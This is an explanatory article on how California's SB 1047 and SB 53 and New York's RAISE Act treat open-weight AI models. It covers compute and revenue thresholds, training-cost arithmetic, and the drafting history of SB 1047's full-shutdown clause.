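# Open-source objections and accommodations in the California and New York frontier AI bills

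## The three bills and what open-weight release means

Between February 2024 and March 2026, legislators in California and New York considered three bills on the safety of the largest AI models. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) passed both houses of the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) became law that December, and the legislature replaced its text three months later. All three bills address rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and put most of their duties on whoever trains the model.

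Some developers give away the weights of the models they train. Other people can then run, alter and share those models, and the developer may never learn who they are. Developers and users of such models objected that the bills, especially SB 1047, required developers to control copies they had already released.

### Weights, compute and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's input. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to the governor, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that is adjusted through training and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The New York State Senate's text of the 2026 RAISE amendment has almost the same definition. Training sets the weights by running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting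 the numbers after each batch. Anyone who has the finished file of weights and the necessary hardware can run the model.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and all three bills use the figure 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. SB 1047's definition of a "computing cluster", a set of linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, gives a sense of scale. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its maximum speed, would need a million seconds to reach 10^26, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer. Compute is convenient for legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

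Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, which changes its weights. It can require far less data than the initial training. The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection illustrated this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in their June 2024 analysis of SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Leaked specifications, which the staff warned might not be reliable, put GPT-4's initial training at 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the initial training data. The examples might teach a model the vocabulary of tax law, or they might undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

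People can also change what a model does without altering its weights, for instance by connecting it to a search engine or other software. SB 1047 used the term "post-training modification" for these changes as well as for fine-tuning.

### Serving a model and publishing it

A developer can serve a model over the internet, keeping the weights on computers it owns or rents and sending users only the answers to their requests. ChatGPT works this way. The developer can log requests, close accounts, put a filter in front of the model, quickly replace the model or switch it off.

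A developer can instead publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they use it. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to download it, and taking the original file off the website does not affect copies already made. A license can forbid certain uses, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can find and sue. The filters and account bans on the developer's servers do not apply to downloaded copies, and anyone with a copy can use fine-tuning to weaken the caution trained into the model.

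New York's amended law uses "deploy" for both courses: a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, alter or copy it, or build it into other software. Much of the debate used the term "open source". The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 defined an open-source model as one "made freely available and that may be freely modified and redistributed", but the final text has no such definition. In ordinary software, "open source" also means that the human-readable source is available. Developers who publish a model's weights often withhold the training data and code used to produce them, so "open-weight" is the more exact term.

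One argument for open release is that it allows outside scrutiny. The Assembly committee conceded that closed tools escape collective oversight because independent experts cannot examine their inner workings. A researcher who has the weights can study the model's internals, repeat a test on a fixed version, and publish the result without permission. Open release also makes access cheaper, because a university laboratory or start-up pays only to run and adapt the model, not to train it. It helps competition too, because several firms can host the same model and undercut one another, and a business that builds on it does not depend on one supplier's prices.

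The worry about open-weight release is misuse that nobody can undo. The committee's examples were deepfake pornography and targeted propaganda, but SB 1047 was aimed at more serious harms, and its opening findings mention cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. If someone discovered a year after release that a model gave real help in making a pathogen, a company that serves the model could block those requests the same day, while a company that had published the weights could do little more than warn people. SB 1047 listed the "inadvertent release" and "escape" of weights among the events that could count as safety incidents, so open-weight developers deliberately do something close to what security staff at closed developers work to prevent. In 2024 the committee, which supported the bill, thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause harm on the scale the bill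 had in view.

### Authors, sponsors and critics

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills. In Sacramento a "sponsor" is an outside group that promotes a bill, and SB 1047 had three:

- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI;
- Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy and also sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025);
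- Encode Justice, a youth-led group that works on AI policy.

Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced the RAISE Act and celebrated its signing in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Governors Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York decided whether to sign their states' bills.

The organized opposition to SB 1047 included the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The Chamber of Commerce put the open-source complaint in a form that others repeated: developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control", and this would deter them from releasing models openly. Critics closer to open-weight development included:

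- Meta, which published the Llama family of open-weight models;
- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups;
- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for work on image recognition;
- Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team;
- Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research company Answer.AI;
- Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing model weights;
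- EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and publishes open models;
- Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser.

### What SB 1047 asked of developers

The final bill applied to "covered models", those above set levels of compute and cost. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft and tampering, build the capability for a full shutdown (eventually limited to copies the developer controlled) and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include tests for whether the model, or a modified version of it, posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage of listed kinds, or comparably grave harm. The developer had to publish the protocol with redactions and let the state's Attorney General see the rest. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for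 much beyond training and evaluation. From 2026, an outside auditor had to check compliance every year. Developers also had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance and report each safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the deadline for incident reports as 72 hours and the maximum penalties as 10 percent of the model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent after that. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to ask whether a customer meant to train a covered model, and proposed CalCompute, a public cluster for research.

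A company that only offers its model through its own servers could meet most of these requirements with staff and money. For an open-weight developer, the hardest requirements were the shutdown capability and the tests on modified versions, because people outside the company would run and modify the model.

### From first drafts to law

The dates and votes below come from the legislatures' action records, as reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, LegiScan's *CA SB53* and, for New York's original bill, PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*.

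| Date | Bill | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | SB 1047 | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 21 May 2024 | SB 1047 | Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 28 August 2024 | SB 1047 | Assembly passes an amended version, 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | SB 1047 | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | SB 1047 | Newsom vetoes it |
| 7 January 2025 | SB 53 | Wiener introduces the bill |
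| 5 March 2025 | RAISE Act | Bores introduces the Assembly version |
| 28 May 2025 | SB 53 | Senate passes it, 37–0 |
| 12 June 2025 | RAISE Act | Both chambers pass it, the Senate by 58–1 |
| 12 September 2025 | SB 53 | Assembly passes an amended version, 59–7 |
| 13 September 2025 | SB 53 | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53 | Newsom signs it |
| 19 December 2025 | RAISE Act | Hochul signs it |
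| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 | The law takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | RAISE Act | Hochul signs the amendment that replaces its text |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act | The amended law takes effect |

SB 1047 went through ten amended versions in under seven months, five in each house, so a criticism of "the bill" may apply to text that was gone by August. The March 2024 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to determine before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities, and to certify under penalty of perjury if they could. Those who could not had to adopt a list of safeguards. In June the Assembly privacy committee removed that early self-certification and put every covered model under the same duties. According to Tech Policy Press, Wiener's main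 changes in August were to drop a proposed new regulator, replace the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and lower the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Opposition in the Senate still grew, from one no vote in May to nine in August.

Newsom, who wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis, then convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Before the group finished its work, Wiener started with a narrower bill, SB 53. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* reported in early 2025 that it contained only two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster. The working group's final report, released in June 2025, strongly emphasized transparency, and in July Wiener rewrote SB 53 around its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises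 from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The new version required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it left out SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements. A Senate analysis from that September gives the Assembly vote as 45–7, but it was written before the roll call was available. Newsom signed the bill a year to the day after the veto. Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* gives its effective date.

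Bores modeled the RAISE Act on SB 1047. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* dates the bill's introduction to 5 March 2025. Both chambers passed it in June, but the legislature did not deliver it to Hochul until 9 December. She signed it ten days later. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws the week before.

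Hochul signed the bill on the condition that the legislature pass a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first on agreed terms. New York governors often do this. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The Senate passed the amendment on 28 January 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*) and the Assembly passed it on 11 March (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*). The amendment repealed the June 2025 text and replaced it with a new one. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), found the new text much closer to SB 53, though New York gives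 developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and California gives them 15 days.

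## Which models and developers the bills cover

Each bill applies only above a certain size, measured by the compute used to build a model, the cost of that compute, or the developer's annual revenue. The bills all use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but combine it with different additional tests. Much of the argument over whether start-ups and open-weight developers had reason to worry is about those additional tests.

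### Compute, cost and revenue

SB 53's compute test counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers) or other material modification by the developer, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025). Publishing the weights does not change the total.

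To be covered by the final SB 1047, a model needed more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million. The developer had to assess the cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, even if it owned its chips or had negotiated a discount. Salaries, data and abandoned experiments did not count.

The revenue test applies to the company rather than the model. A developer meets SB 53's test if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A laboratory inside a large technology group therefore counts as large even if it sells nothing itself.

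Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" with some basic duties, regardless of revenue. Those above a revenue threshold are "large frontier developers" and have additional obligations, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains.

### How the tests changed from draft to draft

| Version | Compute | Cost of compute | Annual revenue |
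|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February to May 2024 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or comparable performance | None | None |
| SB 1047, June 2024 to final text | Over 10^26 FLOP; from 2027, a figure set by a state body | Over $100 million | None |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | None |
| SB 53, committee amendments, July 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | Over $100 million |
| SB 53, as enacted | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | Over $500 million for the additional duties |
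| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $100 million | None |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | Over $500 million for large frontier developers |

The first version of New York's bill also had a separate coverage test for models made by knowledge distillation, which uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one.

Until June 2024, SB 1047 also covered a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Without this test, a developer with better methods could have built an equally capable model with less compute and fallen outside the bill. But the test required developers to forecast benchmark scores before training. It also fixed the standard at 2024 performance, which gets cheaper to reach every year, so the bill would have covered smaller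 and smaller developers. The June amendments removed the test and added the $100 million floor.

The final SB 1047 would have had California's Government Operations Agency set the compute figure by regulation from 2027, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency adopted no regulation, the figure would have stayed at 10^26. The agency could not have changed the $100 million figure, which would have been adjusted only for consumer price inflation.

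The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 used only a compute test. The Assembly privacy committee then added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million, according to the committee's later analysis, which lists the increase among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

Another item on that list matters more for open-weight releases. The July text would have required a developer that had trained one model above 10^26 FLOP to publish a report for every new foundation model it released, including small ones. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data.) The enacted law requires reports only for models above that threshold. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI training compute, estimates that OpenAI used 4.9×10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the threshold, to train gpt-oss-120b,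 an open-weight model from August 2025. Under SB 53, a company with a very large closed model can publish a model of that size without a report.

### What 10^26 operations cost

Whether SB 1047's $100 million floor exempted anyone depends on the price of computing. Take a chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second. That is roughly what Nvidia's H100, a common training chip of 2023 and 2024, achieves if a developer gets 40 percent of its theoretical speed at 16-bit precision. The calculation then runs as follows:

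- 10^26 operations divided by 4×10^14 per second gives 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds.
- Dividing by 3,600 seconds per hour gives about 69 million chip-hours.
- At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million.

At that price, every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP costs over $100 million to train, so the $100 million floor exempts none of them. Training with 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, so the floor would start to exempt models if the price fell to about $1.44 per chip-hour.

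| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4×10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0×10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2×10^25 |
| $3.00 | $208 million | 4.8×10^25 |
| $4.00 | $278 million | 3.6×10^25 |

H100 rentals commonly cost between $2 and $4 an hour in 2024 and 2025, so on that chip the compute test alone decided whether a model was covered. Newer hardware raises the break-even price. Nvidia's B200 has a theoretical speed of about 2.25×10^15 operations per second at the same precision. At 40 percent of that speed, the cost floor matters once the rental price falls below about $3.24 an hour. The bill also counted every operation equally, whatever its precision. Training with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many operations from the same chip, which would raise the H100's break-even price to as much as $2.88. Lower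 utilization reduces the break-even price. At 3×10^14 useful operations per second, 10^26 FLOP takes about 93 million chip-hours and costs $185 million at $2 an hour.

The floor matters when a dollar buys more than 10^18 operations. At ordinary prices in mid-2024, a dollar bought nearly that many.

As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford 10^26 FLOP, so a fixed compute threshold covers more of them, while a fixed cost threshold takes more FLOP to reach. SB 1047 required a model to meet both thresholds, so coverage depended on whichever took more compute to reach. If the price in the example fell to 50 cents an hour, a model would need about 2.9×10^26 FLOP before the bill covered it, even if the agency didn't change the compute threshold.

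### The claim that start-ups would be caught

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed case that these limits would not protect small companies, in a letter to Wiener of 2 August 2024. The firm called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" and wrote that even early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than that on training. As evidence, it cited many start-ups, including several it had funded, that had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

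SB 1047 would have covered a company only if the compute used to train one of its models cost at least $100 million at market prices. Money raised is a poor guide to whether a company would have met that threshold, because a start-up that raises $150 million spends it on staff, data, failed experiments, several models and serving its customers. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction in its estimates for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, comparing spending on final training runs with all the compute used for research and development.

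SB 1047 would have covered some start-ups. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was two years old when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the model's training compute is 5×10^26 FLOP, which would cost nearly $700 million at the prices in the example. The letter is right if "startup" means any young company backed by investors, but not if it means a company that could not afford a compliance staff.

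Andreessen Horowitz also argued in its letter that the bill would soon cover many more models. It said that at least three models (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4) already exceeded 3×10^25 FLOP, up from none sixteen months earlier. But the bill applied that threshold only to fine-tuning an existing covered model, and it counted only the compute added in fine-tuning. None of the three was fine-tuned from a covered model, so the clause did not apply to them. For a newly trained model, the threshold was 10^26 FLOP, more than three times higher. Epoch AI also now estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, below even the fine-tuning threshold. The firm's concern about cost had some basis, because the fine-tuning clause had no minimum cost when it wrote the letter. The final text set a minimum of $10 million.

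The letter argued more convincingly that the bill's thresholds would become outdated. It cited an estimate that training compute was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, and compared the bill with the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a present-day phone. Mozilla and others shared this concern. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) later supported the basic concern, projecting 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

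That projection is a more serious problem for a threshold based on compute alone than for SB 1047, whose cost floor would have risen in FLOP terms as prices fell. The floor also weakens the objection in Andreessen Horowitz's letter that the regulator could change the thresholds after 2027 without any guardrails. Under the final text, the agency could have cut the compute figure to 10^25 FLOP, but a model of that size costs only about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour and would have stayed outside the bill. At that price, the floor would have excluded any model below about 7×10^25 FLOP, however far the agency cut the compute figure. The letter's objection is stronger when applied to increases, because nothing obliged the agency to raise the figure as the technology advanced, which left falling prices as the only automatic protection.

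SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act set no minimum training cost for the models they cover. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models with over 10^26 FLOP, and only the revenue test will distinguish the small companies from the large ones.

### Open-weight models and the 10^26 line in late 2026

No open-weight model is publicly known to have reached 10^26 FLOP as of early December 2026. The largest well-documented one is still Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, for which Meta reported 3.8×10^25 FLOP. If Meta had kept releasing open models and increased their compute at the rate in the Andreessen Horowitz letter, it would have reached 10^26 FLOP about eight months later. Instead, Meta offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own servers, and the leading open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026 used much less compute than Llama 3.1-405B. The estimates below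 come from a table Epoch AI published in May 2026. The last column is Epoch's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Estimated training FLOP | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open | 4.9×10^24 | 141 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | Open | 4.4×10^24 | 145 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Alibaba | Open | 4.8×10^24 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Open | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
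| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Open | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 6.6×10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Closed | 5.0×10^26 (speculative) | 147 |

The open-weight models in the table would need 17 to 24 times as much compute to reach the bills' threshold. The table has no estimates for some newer models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6.

Kimi K3 is the most likely candidate among recent releases. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, promised the weights by 27 July 2026 and described it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on the product page of Kimi (2026). That number overstates the training compute. K3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page gives the active number as 104 billion. A standard approximation is that training takes six operations per active parameter per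 token:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

By this rule, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^26 FLOP. Its predecessor used 15.5 trillion, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). With the same amount of data, K3 would have used about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, and with twice the data it would have used a fifth. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts and developers use more heavily than in 2024. K3 is probably below the threshold, but we can't be sure from its published parameter count.

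The scarcity of chips is one reason for the low figures. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that US export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022. It adds that publishing weights lets outside companies run the laboratories' models for users on their own computing capacity.

The first open-weight model above 10^26 FLOP could come from xAI. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported in February that Musk had confirmed plans to open-source Grok 3, which xAI trained on roughly 200,000 chips. At the useful speed in the earlier example, that many chips would perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks, so the model is very likely above that threshold. xAI does not appear to have released the weights.

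Open-weight models can be strong despite their low compute figures. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores within about one point of Grok 4 on the index, though its estimated compute is less than a hundredth of Grok 4's.

These numbers show how much removing SB 1047's comparable-performance test mattered. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, scores 129 on the same index, well below all five open-weight models in the table. A test fixed to what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could achieve in 2024 would probably have covered most of the leading open-weight models by 2026. Probably none of the five would be covered under the tests that remained. Critics who feared that the bill would reach ordinary open-weight development therefore had a much better case before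 June 2024 than after it. For people worried about misuse, the same change left a growing group of capable models outside the bill. Newsom later raised this weakness of size thresholds in his veto.

### Whom a revenue test treats lightly

A revenue threshold spares small businesses, but it only loosely measures what a developer can afford. A company could raise several billion dollars, train a model above 10^26 FLOP and sell almost nothing for two years. SB 1047 would have applied its full set of duties to that company because of the model's cost. Under SB 53, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a basic report and report serious incidents, but it need not publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

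The affiliate rule narrows this gap only for laboratories that someone else controls. An investor with a large minority stake but no control is not an affiliate, so its revenue does not count. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose sales pass $500 million during 2026 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2027, however capable the models it releases before then.

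SB 53 does not define "gross revenues", so it is unclear whether a nonprofit's donations and research grants count toward the revenue test. This could determine which tier a grant-funded group that publishes open models falls into, although few such groups could pay for 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 had no revenue test, and its definition of a "person" expressly included associations, nongovernmental organizations and groups acting in concert. A loose collaboration of volunteers would therefore have counted as a developer if it had trained a model costing more than $100 million.

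SB 53 could treat a university as a large frontier developer if it trained a model above the compute threshold. The bill's definitions do not exempt academic work, and a large research university takes in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and, often, hospitals. A private laboratory with more money but less annual revenue might not qualify as one. New York's June 2025 text exempted accredited universities engaged in academic research. In California, universities are unlikely to be covered in practice, because they would have to find something like $139 million of computing for one model.

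For Chinese developers, the revenue test matters less than compute and enforcement. SB 53's definitions do not depend on where a company is based or earns its money. Alibaba's worldwide sales would make it a large frontier developer as soon as one of its models crossed 10^26 FLOP, while a younger company such as Moonshot might fall below the revenue line. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presumed that Moonshot would not in practice comply with California's rules and that the state would do nothing about it for now. On the estimate above, those rules may not apply to Moonshot at all. Enforcement would become a problem if a Chinese laboratory trained an open-weight model ten times larger, because anyone in California could download it and the state would have little power over the developer.

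### California's annual review of its definitions

SB 53 leaves these problems to a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, the California Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review is meant to keep the definitions focused on models at the frontier and well-resourced companies.

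The law lists what the department has to take into account, as AGORA's copy sets out:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a preference for matching a federal definition where that serves the law's purposes;
- input from academics, industry, government bodies and "the open-source community";
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them;
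- how simple the test is to apply;
- whether outsiders can verify the result.

The open-source community thus has a right to be heard in the review, but no vote. The law does not define the community, give it a seat on any body or require the department to answer its comments. The department can only recommend changes. The July 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly privacy committee recorded the replacement of that power with a report to the legislature as another response to opponents. Because any change needs a new bill, developers are better protected against a sudden extension of the law than under SB 1047, but raising a threshold that has become too low also takes longer.

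Two of the criteria, clear advance notice and verification by outsiders, could favor open-weight developers. Advance notice matters most to small teams without lawyers. Outsiders can verify training compute more easily for open models, because anyone can count the parameters and some developers publish the number of training tokens. Estimating the compute for Kimi K2 takes one line of arithmetic, while Epoch AI labels its figures for the closed models GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

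The review could also extend the law to open-weight models that it does not now cover. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". According to the committee's July analysis, that month's draft required the Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal promptly if the office concluded that such developers could create substantial catastrophic risk, but did not let the office extend the law to them on its own. The enacted text keeps the warning but drops this procedure, leaving the legislature to decide when to act.

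## The full-shutdown clause and the meaning of control

Every version of SB 1047 required developers to build "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began, and to write down when they would use it. These requirements barely changed between February and August 2024. The argument was about the definition of "full shutdown", which legislators rewrote three times. That definition, in a separate part of the bill, determined whose copies of a model the developer had to be able to stop.

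### From "a person" to "controlled by a developer"

The text that Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024 defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, and every copy and derivative of it, on all machines "within custody, control, or possession of a person", including rented ones. Because "a person" could be almost anyone, a literal reading required stopping every copy that anybody held, which no developer could do after publishing the weights. A more charitable reading is that "a person" meant the developer who had the duty. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and wanted a strong bill, said in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that he had always understood it that way.

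The California Legislature's version of 5 June replaced "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster", where the nonderivative developer is the one who trained the original model. This excluded copies on a stranger's own computer. But strangers often run downloaded models on machines rented from a cloud company, and the definition covered those copies because a cluster operator possessed them. The drafters probably included cluster operators because the bill gave them a separate shutdown duty that used the same term.

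The same version exempted such copies from a full shutdown if people had obtained them under a standard license open to everyone. The licensor could not have granted the license "on a discretionary basis", and the parties could not have negotiated it separately. The first condition was not always easy to judge. Meta made people request access before they could download Llama, and a lawyer could argue about whether granting such a request was discretionary.

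The next rewrite appeared in *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The committee dropped the license exception and the list of machines. A full shutdown now meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer".

The committee limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" because it was also closing a loophole. The earlier text counted an unmodified copy as a derivative and exempted derivatives from most of the bill, so a developer could have copied its model onto other hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee closed the loophole by making developers responsible for derivatives as well as the original. Without the limit, the shutdown duty would then have extended to every downloaded copy.

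The second item, "a covered model", had no such limit. The committee may have thought it needed none. If every copy is a derivative, the covered model can only be the original that the developer trained and presumably still holds. But readers had to combine two definitions to see this, and a worried reader who stopped at "a covered model" could conclude that the old problem remained. The word "any" was also loose, since a developer able to stop only its training run could have claimed to have the required capability.

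The final text corrected both points. Under its definition, a full shutdown meant stopping three things together: training, the covered model itself if it was "controlled by a developer", and every derivative under a developer's control. The second limit was probably added in one of the versions that LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates to 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The final bill also directed developers to consider, before shutting down a model, whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

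The final text still referred ambiguously to models controlled by "a developer" rather than "the developer". If one company publishes a covered model and a second company, which has trained a covered model of its own, runs a copy of it, that copy is a derivative controlled by "a developer", though not by the one that published it. A court would be unlikely to hold the first company responsible for shutting down the copy, but a similar ambiguity in "a person" had caused months of argument.

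The committee's June rewrite also extended the duty to more models by abolishing the self-certification that had exempted some of them. Open-weight developers would have struggled to certify their models anyway, because the certification had to account for later modifications and anyone can modify an open-weight model. They gained more from the new definition, which no longer extended the duty to copies they did not control.

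### Why people feared a kill switch

Under the February wording, if a full shutdown included everybody's copies, an open-weight developer could comply only by building a remote off switch into the model before releasing it. The California Chamber of Commerce read the bill this way. In the letter the committee quoted, it complained that requiring developers to build shutdown capabilities "into their models" would make it harder to release those models openly. It found the 5 June exception hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

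Such a switch would not have worked, because the user of a downloaded model chooses the program that runs it. A developer could ship a program that checks with a server before each session and stops when told to, but a user could delete the check or load the weights with different software. Read literally, the February text therefore imposed an impossible duty on any developer that did not keep its weights private. The 5 June version also required a senior officer of the company to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

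People who built products on open-weight models worried instead that the maker, or the state of California, might one day turn off a model they depended on.

The committee acknowledged that the clause had been "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". It explained that after its changes, developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of into the model itself. In practice, developers would stop the jobs on their own machines, which any competent operator can already do. The committee said the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

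The belief persisted even after the committee's rewrite. Two months later, in August 2024, Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill required large models to include a kill switch, and warned that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete.

Part of the reason is that the legislature kept the alarming sentence about "a full shutdown" and corrected it in a definition elsewhere in the bill, so anyone who read only the list of duties saw no change. Summaries had the same effect. The law firm Benesch listed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown of the covered model" among the early bill's requirements without saying whose copies that meant. Even the committee that had written the fix later described SB 1047, in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, as having required the capability for "a system-wide shutdown", with no mention of control.

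The fix did not address a related complaint from critics. Developers no longer had to be able to stop copies outside their control, but they could still be liable for what some of those copies did. A company deciding whether to publish its weights could easily see the two risks as the same.

### Which copies a developer controls

The final bill never defined control, though it used "controlled by" in several places besides the shutdown clause. The developer's duties to protect a model against theft and unsafe modification, and to report safety incidents, applied to derivatives only if the developer controlled them.

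American lawyers know the phrase "custody, control, or possession", which appears in the early drafts, from the rules on handing over documents in a lawsuit. Courts disagree about what "control" means in those rules. Some ask whether a party has the legal right to obtain a document, and others ask whether it can obtain the document in practice. The difference matters for AI models because a license can give a developer rights over a copy of its model that it has no practical way to shut down.

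The table applies each version of the definition to five copies of the same open-weight model.

| Copy | February 2024 | 5 June 2024 | June committee text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own hosted service | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| The developer's copy on rented cloud machines | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| A stranger's download on the stranger's computer | Unclear | Not included | Not included | Not included |
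| A stranger's download on rented cloud machines | Unclear | Not included if the license was standard | Not included | Not included |
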